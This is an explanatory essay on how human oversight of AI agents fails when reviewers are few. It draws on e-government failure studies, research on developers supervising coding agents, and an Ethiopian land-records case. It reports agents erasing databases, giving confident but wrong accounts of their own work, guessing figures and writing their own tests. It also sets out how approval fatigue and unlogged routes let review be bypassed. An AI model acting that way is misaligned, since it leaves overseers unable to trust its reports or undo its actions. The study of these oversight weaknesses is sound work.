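# Overseeing AI agents where reviewers are few: evidence from e-government and banking systems in developing countries

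## Design-reality gaps and what oversight assumes

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out a task in several steps and takes actions itself, such as sending a message, changing a record or making a payment. A chatbot can draft a letter for an official to send, but an agent in a benefits office might read an application, look the applicant up in a register, conclude that a document is missing and write to the applicant before anyone has opened the file.

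Human oversight means the arrangements that let people check, correct, stop or reverse what an automated system does. A strict version puts a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve an output before it takes effect. A looser version lets the agent act and has someone later look at the audit log, a stored record of what the system did, when, and on what information. Both versions need a reviewer, a person whose job includes checking the system's outputs or actions.

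Many government offices, banks and clinics in poorer countries have few people who could review an AI agent's work, or lack the records a check would need. These shortages predate AI agents, and since the 1990s researchers in development informatics (also called ICT4D, the study of information and communication technologies in developing countries) have studied what happens when an institution installs a system designed for people, skills and data it does not have. Their cases are customs databases, accounting packages and personnel systems, which are technically very different from AI agents. But the best-known explanation to come out of them, Richard Heeks's model of design-reality gaps, concerns the assumptions behind a system more than its technology. That makes it relevant to oversight rules, whose writers also make many assumptions.

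### What an oversight rule takes for granted

When designers require an official to approve every payment an agent proposes, they assume the official has time to check each one. Suppose an office has two reviewers who each spend six hours a day checking cases, at ten minutes a case. Their review capacity, the number of outputs they can check properly in a given time, is 72 cases a day. If the agent proposes 500 payments a day, either 428 of them wait or the reviewers approve cases they have not read.

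The rule also depends on skilled reviewers. A reviewer has to know the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer that looks right, and has to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Even a skilled reviewer needs records to judge the output against. If the only evidence about an applicant is a file that the agent compiled, the reviewer can check little beyond whether the file is consistent.

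Oversight also assumes that a reviewer who finds a mistake has the authority to stop the system, and that there is some way to undo what the agent has already done. A junior clerk may not have the authority to stop a system that a minister launched. An office can correct a wrong entry in a register if it kept the old one, but it may never recover money that went to the wrong account.

A large bank with an audit department may easily satisfy all five assumptions. Heeks's model is a way to examine what happens in an institution that satisfies only two or three.

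### How the model works

Heeks, who worked at the University of Manchester, set out the model in a 2002 article, *Information Systems and Developing Countries*. He used the term "design-actuality gaps" there and "design-reality gaps" in later papers, with the same meaning.

The model starts from three outcomes that Heeks (2003) distinguished in *eGovernment in Africa*: total failure, partial failure and success. In a total failure, the system never comes into use or its owners abandon it at once. A municipal government in southern Africa introduced a land licensing system that nobody ever used, largely because powerful groups were profiting from the existing licensing process. In a partial failure, the system is used, but it misses major goals or has serious unwanted results. South Africa's government put touch-screen kiosks in remote communities in North-West Province, and people liked them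 at first. But the kiosks had no local or updated content, fell into disuse and were gone in less than a year. Heeks also counts a project as a partial failure if it succeeds for one group and fails for another. At Ghana's Volta River Authority, most finance managers were pleased with a new accounts and personnel system, but some of their junior staff resented it and would not use it. In a success, most stakeholder groups attain their major goals without significant unwanted results.

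To explain which outcome a project gets, Heeks compares two things: the setting as it is, and the setting as the system's design assumes it to be. The distance between them is the gap, and the wider it is, the greater the risk of failure. He measures it along seven dimensions, whose initials give the acronym ITPOSMO:

- information: the data an organisation holds and how it moves
- technology: hardware and software
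- processes: what users and others actually do
- objectives and values, where Heeks puts culture and politics, and which he regards as the key dimension
- staffing and skills: both the number of people and their competence
- management systems and structures
- other resources, mainly time and money

For each dimension, an assessor describes what the design requires and what exists, then rates the gap between them as low, medium or high. The assessor uses the ratings together to judge how likely the project is to fail, but the model has no formula for combining them into a probability.

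Transferring a design from one country to another is one situation that reliably produces wide gaps. Heeks's 2002 article gives the example of a health information system in the Philippines that followed an American design. The design required skilled programmers, skilled project managers, sound technical infrastructure and managers who wanted the kinds of reports that an American health care organisation uses. The Philippine public health service had none of these, and the system failed. Of the seven dimensions, staffing, technology and information would all have high gap ratings, even if the software had been flawless.

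The other main source is a mismatch between a rational design and a political workplace, which Heeks calls a hard-soft gap. *eGovernment in Africa* describes a scientific information system for a Ministry of Fisheries in East Africa. Its designers expected officials to make strategic decisions in a structured way, using formal information. But officials relied on informal information and gut feeling, their decisions were personal and sometimes political, and the ministry had no structures to support the kind of strategic decision-making the designers had assumed. The decision makers ignored the information the system produced. *Causes of E-Government Success and Failure* (Heeks, 2003), a summary of the model from the same year, adds that trouble also commonly arises when systems built for private companies are pushed into public offices.

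The intranet at Johannesburg's metropolitan council is a contrasting case. It mostly ran on technology the council already owned and carried information that councillors and staff wanted. The developers had the necessary skills, and senior politicians expected to benefit from it. The project was cheap, grew in small steps and had no pressing deadline. Heeks rates it a success, and the council later extended the intranet to community leaders. On his account, the project succeeded because it required little change from existing conditions.

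### Closing a gap after the system arrives

Few designs fit the institution when they arrive, so much depends on what local staff can change afterwards. Heeks calls these changes improvisation. Staff can change the system to fit the institution (design improvisation) or change the institution to fit the system (actuality improvisation). In the Philippine health service, design improvisation might have meant cutting the reports down to those that managers would read, and actuality improvisation might have meant hiring and training programmers. Design improvisation is usually quicker, if the system allows it.

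Heeks argued that systems which impose many assumptions leave less room for improvisation, and so are riskier in places far from where their designers worked. A word processor lets an office organise its work more or less as before, but a decision-support system has built-in assumptions about who decides, in what order, on what data and with what aim. A local team that wants to change one of these assumptions may have to change the rest.

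He also argued for designs that can be divided. If a project supports one function at a time, or begins with simple clerical tasks and adds harder ones later, staff can find a misfit while it is still small, and the working parts survive if another fails. Some evidence from outside his own cases supports this. A World Bank survey of public-sector computer projects in Africa, which Heeks cites, found that ambitious or complex ones were the most likely to fail. Two decades of further literature point the same way. *Success and failure of ICT for economic development (ICT4EcD) projects* (Nzuza and Siebörger, 2025) reviewed 20 articles and listed incremental implementation, including pilot projects, among seven factors that contribute to success. Neither finding comes from a controlled comparison, and small projects may also succeed more often because they attempt easier things.

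Somebody has to notice the gap between a system's design and the organisation's reality, and know which of the two to change. Heeks gives that role to "hybrids", people who understand both the organisation's work and the technology. A programmer who has never processed a licence will not see that a required field asks for something applicants don't have. A licensing clerk will see this immediately but may not know that the field could be made optional. Heeks recommended both hybrids and modular, incremental projects to African governments as ways of closing gaps, but hybrids are scarcest in the institutions that need them most.

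### Where the 85% failure figure comes from

A common claim about digital government in developing countries is that 35% of projects are total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes. People often shorten this to "85% fail".

The three percentages are usually cited to Heeks's working paper *Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (February 2003). A later book chapter, *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014), quotes them from Heeks along with his definitions of the outcomes. They have also appeared without attribution to him. In November 2004 Robert Schware, a World Bank specialist, gave them at a seminar in Bangalore, and the news agency PTI reported them as the Bank's estimate in Rediff's *85% e-gov plans have failed* (2004). A web page from Heeks's institute in Manchester, reposted on a blog as *Success and Failure in eGovernment Projects* (2011), introduces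 them with "it is estimated" and links elsewhere for more on the rates. Masiero writes in *The Origins of Failure* that the estimate rests on survey data specific to their time and place.

The figure changed as it spread. The Conversation's *Digital government isn't working in the developing world. Here's why* reports 30% total failures, 50–60% partial failures and fewer than 20% successes. It applies these figures to digital government projects everywhere and describes partial failure in terms of budget overruns and missed deadlines. Heeks meant missed goals and harmful results, whereas a project can be useful even if it is late and over budget. Peixoto, a governance specialist at the World Bank, takes "fewer than 20 percent" from the Bank's *Digital Dividends* report.

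The 85% total may be older than the working paper. Heeks and Stanforth (2007), in *Understanding e-government project trajectories from an actor-network perspective*, list estimates of the share of e-government projects that fail in some way, including 60% from the consultancy Gartner in 2002, 60–80% from the United Nations in 2003, and up to 85% from a publication in 2000. The match with 35 plus 50 could be a coincidence, but it makes the number's appearance in several places weak evidence that several people measured it.

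Heeks was more careful than most who quote him. In the 2002 article he wrote that nobody knows for certain what proportion of information systems in developing countries fail. *eGovernment in Africa* says the same of Africa, where the greatest barrier to an estimate is lack of evidence, and even aid donors rarely seem to produce evaluations. The limited evidence it offers includes his own survey of eleven African e-government projects, which found two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes. That sample is very small and was not random. Even in a random sample of eleven, a true success rate of 15% would give about a 17% chance of finding no successes, so the survey fits the famous estimate but would fit a rate of 5% or 20% as well.

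Failure seems to have been common, though mostly partial, in the projects researchers looked at around 2000. The estimate can't show that developing countries do worse than rich ones. Schware told the same seminar that there were equally sad statistics for the United States and Europe. The estimate also doesn't give a failure rate for AI agents or for any kind of oversight.

### What staffing contributes

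For human oversight, the cause of most interest is a lack of staff, but a failure rate alone doesn't identify causes. In *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021) made the largest attempt to sort them. They found 86 studies of e-government success and failure, kept 64, and identified 18 causal factors. They then traced these factors to 181 root causes, which they sorted under Heeks's seven dimensions.

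The factors with the most root causes are inadequate requirements engineering (working out what the system has to do) with 22, inadequate project management with 19, and missing or incomplete features with 16. Staffing and skills shortfalls rank twelfth of 18. By dimension, management systems and structures have the most root causes with 46, followed by processes with 28 and technology with 26. Staffing ranks below all three.

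That ranking is less informative than it looks because each root cause is a distinct item on a diagram. A factor with many root causes is one that the literature has divided finely, and it may not have caused many projects to fail. The order changes considerably when factors are ranked by the number of studies Nyansiro and colleagues cite for each. Project management has twelve studies, staffing and business process management have ten each, and requirements engineering has eight. Missing features, which ranks third by root causes, has four. Counting studies is also crude, but it places staffing close to the top.

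The synthesis is also hard to apply to oversight because, when Nyansiro and colleagues discuss staffing, they mostly mean the project team that plans, builds and installs the system. They say little about whether anyone had the time and knowledge to check its output once it was running. An office could have an excellent project team and no reviewers, so the twelfth place does not show whether a shortage of reviewers is dangerous.

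Nyansiro and colleagues also conclude that projects fail through a combination of factors spread over all seven dimensions. The spread is partly a result of their method, since they sorted the causes under those seven headings. Their claim that factors combine is more persuasive, and the individual cases support it. The fisheries ministry's system, for example, had gaps on at least four dimensions at once.

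### Objections to the model

Governments buy systems to change how they work, so some of the gap between a system's design and current practice is intended. A tax office that installs software to stop officials taking bribes, for example, wants the design to differ from current practice. This is a problem for the idea that a good fit between system and setting brings success, because the safest system would then be one that changes nothing. Heeks raises this problem himself in *eGovernment in Africa*.

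He replies by treating the gap as a measure of risk. More change may bring larger benefits but also makes failure more likely, so a project's leaders have to choose how much to attempt. This makes the argument consistent, but it means that "reduce the gap" is no longer always the right advice. A manager has to separate the gaps that are the purpose of the project from the accidental ones. The anti-bribery software needs a gap in objectives and values, but it doesn't benefit from also requiring a network connection that the district offices don't have.

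Hindsight is a more serious worry, because researchers have usually rated gaps after they knew how the project ended. Every organisation has some mismatches, and a researcher who knows that a system failed will look for them and find them, but will describe the same mismatches as minor if the system succeeded. The paired cases of the fisheries ministry and the Johannesburg intranet are convincing, but they are open to this suspicion because Heeks knew how both projects ended.

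The defence is that the model can be used earlier. The Manchester web page in *Success and Failure in eGovernment Projects* offers structured, quantified questions for projects still in planning, and at least one team applied the model to a land records system in an Ethiopian city while the project was under way. Early use reduces hindsight bias in the ratings. But to show that the ratings predict outcomes, several assessors would have to rate a few dozen projects independently before launch, and someone would have to compare the ratings with the outcomes some years later. Until such a test is done, the model is best treated as a good checklist with a plausible theory behind it.

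A third complaint is that the model assumes a single design and a single reality, although designers can have different aims and users can work in different conditions. Heeks and Stanforth's study of Sri Lanka's Ministry of Finance gives an example. The Asian Development Bank and the ministry's leaders agreed on the idea of a single integrated financial system. Consultants from an international accounting firm then recommended packaged software costing US$40 million initially and US$2 million a year after that. The departments and line ministries that would have had to run it felt little or no ownership, and were unwilling to release staff to work with the consultants full time. The proposal fitted the leaders' view of the ministry but not the departments' view. Heeks and Stanforth say that most models of e-government projects do not capture this politics.

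The verdict on a project varies in the same way. In *Analysing e-Government Project Failure*, Stanforth describes success and failure as subjective assessments that change with time and with the standpoint of the person judging. In the teaching notes to his 2003 working paper, Heeks asks students whether an e-government project has just one design, or just one reality. The practical answer is to rate the gaps separately for each group with a stake in the system, and to treat a large disagreement between the groups as a finding. This takes longer and makes a single overall rating harder to defend, but it is probably worth the trouble for oversight, because the manager who bought the agent and the clerk who has to approve its payments are likely to give very different accounts of how much time there is for checking.

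Masiero criticised the model for listing types of gap but not their causes, so she extended it in a study of ration cards in India.

### An oversight rule as a design

Heeks built the model for information systems, whereas an oversight rule is an instruction about what people will do with a system. Treating the rule as a design with its own gap is therefore an inference. Heeks did not write about AI agents, and none of the cases above tests the idea. The inference has some support in his 2002 article, where he observed that the model also applies to the techniques people use to implement a system, because a technique also comes from somewhere and carries assumptions about the organisation that will use it. A requirement for human approval closely fits that description.

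The table takes the rule from earlier, that an official must approve every payment an agent proposes, through the seven dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rule assumes | What a wide gap looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Records that come from somewhere other than the agent | The agent compiled the only file on the case |
| Technology | A screen that shows what the agent did, and a control that stops it | The log sits with the vendor and the connection is unreliable |
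| Processes | Payments wait until someone has decided | Payments leave on a fixed date, read or unread |
| Objectives and values | Managers want to find errors | Managers want the backlog gone |
| Staffing and skills | Enough reviewers who know the work and the agent's usual mistakes | One clerk approves everything between other duties |
| Management systems and structures | A reviewer may halt the system, and her superiors will back her | Only the ministry or the vendor can switch it off |
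| Other resources | Money and time for checking and for putting mistakes right | The budget covers the licence and nothing else |

Offices can also improvise when overseeing agents. An office short of reviewers can change itself by hiring and training people, or it can change the rule or the agent. For instance, the agent could prepare only one simple type of payment and leave the rest to staff, so that reviewers get no more cases than they can read. Heeks's argument for divisible designs would favour starting with a limit like this.

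The failure of an oversight rule is probably harder to notice than failure in the systems Heeks studied. Anyone who visited the ministry could have found out that officials were ignoring the fisheries system. But when a reviewer with 500 cases and time to review only 72 approves them all, the payments still go out on schedule and the audit log shows a human approval for each one. The gap stays hidden until someone checks the approvals themselves.

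## Software developers supervising AI agents

Software developers are probably the best-equipped people overseeing AI agents. They know the work they hand over, have tools for checking it, and can undo many mistakes. A coding agent reads a program's files, changes them, runs commands and reports back, and the developer decides what to accept. If oversight is weak even here, a shortage of staff can't be the only reason.

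### What the overseers do

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 people who used coding agents at work. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and twelve used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. In video interviews of about an hour each, held in July and August 2025, the researchers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, then sorted the answers into themes. They sought heavy users in well-funded firms, expecting that whatever these people found hard would be harder for everyone else.

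Much of the oversight happened before the agent started. Developers set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete, and wrote standing instructions about the project. They then planned the job with the agent and broke it into small pieces that they could test separately. Few watched the agent work. They mostly checked afterwards, by reading the changed code, running tests or having a second AI model review the work.

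Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that developers skipped live monitoring because the tasks were short. On production software, an agent typically ran for between a few dozen seconds and a minute. Runs have since become longer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about its coding agent, recommends a newer model for large tasks that take hours. Reviewing only at the end is riskier for tasks that long, because the agent may have built hours of work on an early mistake.

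The developers struggled at every stage. They found it hard to know how much to spell out, since an agent can miss a requirement that any colleague would take for granted. The agents' explanations of their own work were unreliable. One developer estimated that they were wrong about a tenth of the time but sounded just as confident. Correcting an agent partway through a task often failed, so developers stopped it and started again. Reviewing was slow because they had not written the code and understood it only superficially. They also had to reread all of it after each correction in case the agent had changed something else.

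### Shortcuts in review

The developers coped by checking something easier than the code. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Some treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, although the tests could miss errors and the agent had sometimes written them itself. Others skimmed the summaries and the names of new functions for anything odd.

They also tended to trust the agent when they didn't know enough to judge its work. One participant had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had read every line and the code looked legitimate to him, but he admitted, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." This is the shortcut that matters most for understaffed institutions, because even an experienced programmer who read all of it couldn't tell whether the code was good.

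Not everyone took shortcuts. One developer approved every line of serious software himself, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on him knowing how it worked. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary for handling the amount of output. That seems fair, but interviews can't measure how many errors got through.

A larger survey suggests that the pressure is widespread. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 coding agent users in August and September 2026. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in plausible-looking code. While 83% said agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so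 the percentages are only approximate for developers in general.

### Finding errors in finished work

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, measured how many errors people caught. They ran three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology firm. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for tasks such as comparing prices. It produces a trace, a written list of the steps it planned and took, with summaries and screenshots.

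In the first study, participants ran the agent on several tasks at once and could read the whole trace. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent failed to find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got the right figure.

The second study tested shorter summaries of the trace. Participants judged answers using either a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, or a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between summaries, so the ranking is only suggestive. The reasons participants gave are more informative. Those who accepted a wrong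 answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, the researchers added the checklist to the full trace and linked each item to highlighted evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new display for the other four. They could search the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

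| Measure | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when participants caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Average confidence when participants missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The counts of wrong answers caught are calculated from the averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new display did not help participants catch any more errors. Overall accuracy rose slightly because participants accepted two right answers that they had rejected when using the ordinary trace. The largest change was in participants' confidence, which rose most when they were wrong.

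These estimates are rough because there were only twelve participants. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved on caught errors includes zero, and the interval for the extra confidence on missed errors only just excludes it. The checklists might raise confidence because the researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick beside it. The checklists made the agent's account easier to read but did not add an independent source. Participants could check the open web, and many redid the task themselves, but they still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

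### Approving actions one at a time

An agent can do damage before it has finished any work to review, for instance by deleting files or sending private data to a public website. Many coding agents therefore ask permission before certain actions, which puts a human in the loop in the strict sense.

To test how well people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%). The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automated classifier, which sorts commands into safe and risky, blocked 89% of the same commands.

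Anthropic published these figures while making that classifier the default, so it had a commercial reason to make manual approval look bad. The testers also worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Even so, if real developers refused three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

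In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. They may think harder about plans, which are less frequent and more informative, or plans may be more likely to need changes.

Developers who review code carefully do not always review agents' actions carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for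 how much people used agents. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that the user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had allowed all actions without prompting. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effects, such as an instruction to run a setup script whose contents the user couldn't see. Because the reports cover only failures, they can't show how often approval succeeds, but they do show that some people approve things they have no means of judging. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of 115, adds that tools should not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue.

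### How overseeing can weaken the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the job itself causes such lapses, because overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities it requires. Their position paper builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the rare cases when the system needs help.

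They describe several ways this can happen. First, an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than a person can read them while also trying to do their own work. The survey and the interviews with developers support this directly.

Frequent requests then tire people out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which Mitchell and colleagues cite, uses the term "approval fatigue" for the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. This is a vendor's description, but Anthropic's later experiment measured a fall from 17% to 5%, which is consistent with it. That evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had said whether it chose the timing of the dangerous request at random.

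Automation bias and anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, make tired reviewers more likely to agree with the agent. Mitchell and colleagues cite experiments on both that predate today's agents. More recently, the participants who accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable showed the same problem.

The evidence that overseers lose skill through lack of practice is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a multicentre observational study of endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither group was overseeing an agent, and brain connectivity is at best an indirect sign of lost skill. The claim is plausible, but a proper test would follow the same overseers for months or years and regularly measure how well they did the work unaided.

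Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that the damage could make the next version of an agent harder to check. Developers often train AI systems on human approval, so if tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training will reward those qualities. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened.

The argument is well supported for attention within a working session but much less so for skill over a career. An institution can act on the part about attention now, and the part about skill is a reason to keep staff doing some of the work themselves.

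### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies in six groups:

- Strategic friction makes people think before they approve, for example by recording their own decision before they see the agent's.
- Decision design saves attention for the actions that need judgement. An agent may do routine things without asking, present related actions as one batch, or pass through automatic checks first.
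- Behavioural monitoring tests the reviewers, for example by planting known errors and counting how many they catch.
- Training includes regular practice at the task without AI.
- Scheduling covers breaks, rotation and shared shifts.
- Role design means choosing reviewers who know the work, who gain nothing from approving it, and whose targets don't punish them for taking time.

Planted errors look especially useful because they measure whether reviewers catch mistakes before approving work. Anthropic's experiment was in effect a large test of this kind. But Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well without checking any better. Most of the other remedies take staff time, and a team of two has little room for rotation.

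The list is drawn from earlier research, and some items may work poorly when applied to agents. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Policies that the users wrote in advance blocked fewer overreaching actions than approval of each action or review by a model. Limits set in advance may still work if an expert writes them, but the institution would then need that expertise too.

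Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, including the view that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks a person to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to settle. There is some evidence of adaptation, though. Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, which could mean they had learned which actions to check.

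Mitchell and colleagues say that better explanations and logs help but don't solve the problem, because people rarely read them closely and an explanation can itself increase misplaced trust. The third study of Magentic-UI supports this, since a clearer display made people more confident but no better at catching errors.

The last view is that oversight will become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this yet, that current rules still require oversight, and that training on human approval can't replace oversight if the approval is careless. They say less about a more immediate alternative, replacing most human approvals with an automated check. Anthropic's figures support that approach for coding commands, although the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production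 systems.

### What a small public office may lack

The developers in these studies knew their field, but they fell back on trusting the agent when they worked outside it, as with the unfamiliar programming language. If an office assigns review to whoever is free, its reviewers would be in that position from the start. An experienced clerk may find review easier, because a routine application is much shorter than a large code change and she may have seen thousands like it. Dhanorkar and colleagues reasonably expect other groups to find oversight harder, but they did not test this.

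Developers also have tests that can show within minutes whether a change has broken something, but most administrative decisions have no equivalent. A benefits office may discover that it wrongly refused an application only if the applicant appeals, which could take months, and many people never do. Until then, its reviewers get almost no information about which of the decisions they approved were wrong, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

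The third advantage is version history, a stored record of every earlier state of the files. It lets a developer see exactly what an agent changed and restore the old version, which a register that overwrites old entries does not allow. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected an agent's changes were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. This is only a correlation, but having something concrete to inspect may well help.

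Even developers can't reverse everything an agent does. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased databases. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, developers wanted firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects in more than half of the responses. Public offices have at least as much reason to want these, because many of their agents' actions would affect people outside the office. If an agent wrongly writes to tell a family that its benefit has ended, the office can send a correction, but the family may already have acted on the first letter.

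## Land records in an Ethiopian city

Restricting and logging a system's actions does not help reviewers oversee work that staff do outside it. In one Ethiopian city, public servants sometimes bypassed a new land records system for personal gain. Lessa, Negash and Belachew studied the system while the city was still introducing it, in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*.

A city's land records typically show who holds each plot, where its boundaries are and what the holder owes. These records have become more important in Ethiopian cities as the government replaces an older permit system with long-term leases, a change described in *Post Project Success Evaluation* (2017), a thesis on property registration in Addis Ababa. A lease on a well-located plot can be valuable, so officials who can change, lose or delay a record have an opportunity to take bribes.

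### Faster records and a way around them

The system made land information quicker and simpler to retrieve. But the city had put only part of it into use, and officials occasionally bypassed it. Lessa and colleagues therefore call it both a partial success and a partial failure.

Both halves of that verdict can be true because they depend on different cases. Retrieval is faster on average if staff use the system for most of their work. Protection against corruption depends on the few cases in which somebody has paid for a favour, and officials have the most reason to handle those cases outside the system.

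Suppose an office completes 1,000 land transactions a month. Staff put 900 through the system, and nine of those are improper. They handle the other 100 outside it, and 30 of those are improper. A reviewer who checked every log entry without error would find only nine of the 39 improper transactions. The office would report an error rate of 1%, but the true rate would be 3.9%. Adding reviewers would not change either rate, because the log doesn't include the transactions handled outside the system. These figures are invented, but any office where staff choose which cases to keep off the record has the same problem.

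Partial implementation probably makes this worse. A decision made on paper would be suspicious in itself if the system handled every type of transaction, but while some types still legitimately go through the old procedure, an official who avoided the system on purpose can say that the case wasn't ready for it.

To find the missing cases, somebody has to compare the log with a source the official does not control. In a land office, that could be the fees paid into the bank, the certificates landholders hold or the buildings on the plots. A certificate with no matching entry shows that someone bypassed the system. The city could also make the official record necessary for something landholders want. If banks refused to lend against a plot without a matching entry, fewer people would pay for an unofficial certificate.

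An office would have the same weakness if a reviewer had to approve each change an AI agent proposed to the land register, but the register could also be changed without review. A clerk might still be able to edit it by hand, or the agent might have a second tool that writes to the database without approval. The audit log would then be accurate but would omit those changes. Before deciding who approves the agent's proposals, the office needs a list of every way to change the register.

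The office also needs to know why people use the other routes. Staff may bypass the system because the network is down and applicants are waiting. If the office closes the manual route, those applicants lose their service. It could instead keep the route for emergencies, require a second signature and have someone enter each case in the system afterwards.

### Where the gaps were

Lessa and colleagues gathered data from four stakeholder groups and used the seven dimensions of Heeks's model to compare the expectations built into the design with what they found. The gaps were more serious in management systems and structures, staffing, and the objectives and values of the people involved than in some components of the system itself.

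This pattern fits the mixed result. The technology sped up retrieval, but the organisation did not make sure that staff always used it.

A project may be meant to create a gap between its objectives and values and those of officials, as with a tax office's anti-bribery software. If some officials earn money from irregular land deals, the city has to change their behaviour rather than the design's purpose.

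In *Lessons Learned from an e-Government Implementation* (2012), the same researchers assessed an Ethiopian government project that they considered successful. They again collected data from four groups, and reported smaller gaps in only two dimensions, "processes" and "management systems and structures". The gaps were larger in the other five, including "staffing and skills" and "objectives and values".

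The successful project had larger gaps than the land project on five of seven dimensions, which is hard to explain if the size of the gaps determines the risk of failure. One explanation is that good management can make up for weaknesses elsewhere. Both projects had notable gaps in staffing and values, but the management gap was serious in the land project and smaller in the successful one. If so, this suggests that managers who insist on an oversight procedure can keep it going with too few trained staff.

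The comparison is too weak to establish that. "Higher" may only mean higher than the same project's other gaps, in which case a high gap in one project could be smaller than a low gap in another. The two projects also differ in many other ways that could explain the results. Still, the comparison is a reason not to add the seven ratings into a single score, which could hide the one dimension that mattered most.

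### The action plan

Lessa and colleagues used the ratings to propose an action plan for institutionalising the land system, or making it the office's normal way of working. The most serious gaps were in management, staffing and values, so software changes alone were unlikely to close them. The examples below, which are not from the plan, show the difference between changing the system and changing the organisation.

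| Serious gap | Possible change to the system | Possible change to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Management systems and structures | Send managers a list of unfinished cases | Make one manager answerable for every land transaction, including those on paper |
| Staffing | Simplify the screens so that new clerks learn them quickly | Create permanent posts and train replacements before people leave |
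| Objectives and values | Record who viewed or changed each entry | Have a separate office compare certificates with entries and discipline officials who bypass the system |

Most of the system changes work only if the organisation does its part. For example, a log of who changed an entry does not deter fraud if nobody reads it, or if the person who reads it shares in the profits.

There appears to be no published report of whether the city carried out the plan. Lessa and colleagues republished the study as a book chapter in 2015, and the abstract of a 2016 reprint still presents the plan as a proposal. The study therefore shows that gap analysis can produce a plan, but provides no evidence of whether the plan helped.

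*Sustainability Framework for E-Government Success* (Ferede, 2015), a later doctoral thesis by the lead researcher, examines why some government systems last. It covers WoredaNet, a different Ethiopian project, which connects government offices down to the woreda, or district. The government had invested heavily in the network, but its services kept running in some districts and stopped in others. Ferede compared messaging, video conferencing and internet services in four districts, and traced the differences mainly to organisational and environmental factors.

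Ferede also observes that evaluations usually measure immediate success and neglect whether it lasts. The thesis draws on earlier research to list threats to lasting success, including outside experts who leave when a project closes and government IT staff who leave for better pay. A city that once had enough staff could therefore be short again two years later.

A project of the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency, developed a land information system in Mozambique called SIGIT. According to MCC's *Lesson Learned*, an evaluation found that this system, too, had not proved sustainable and was no longer widely used. MCC concluded that projects need enough flexibility to deal with early problems during the rollout. A mid-project rating could help find those problems, but someone still needs the money and authority to act on them.

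### The Epidemiology Service

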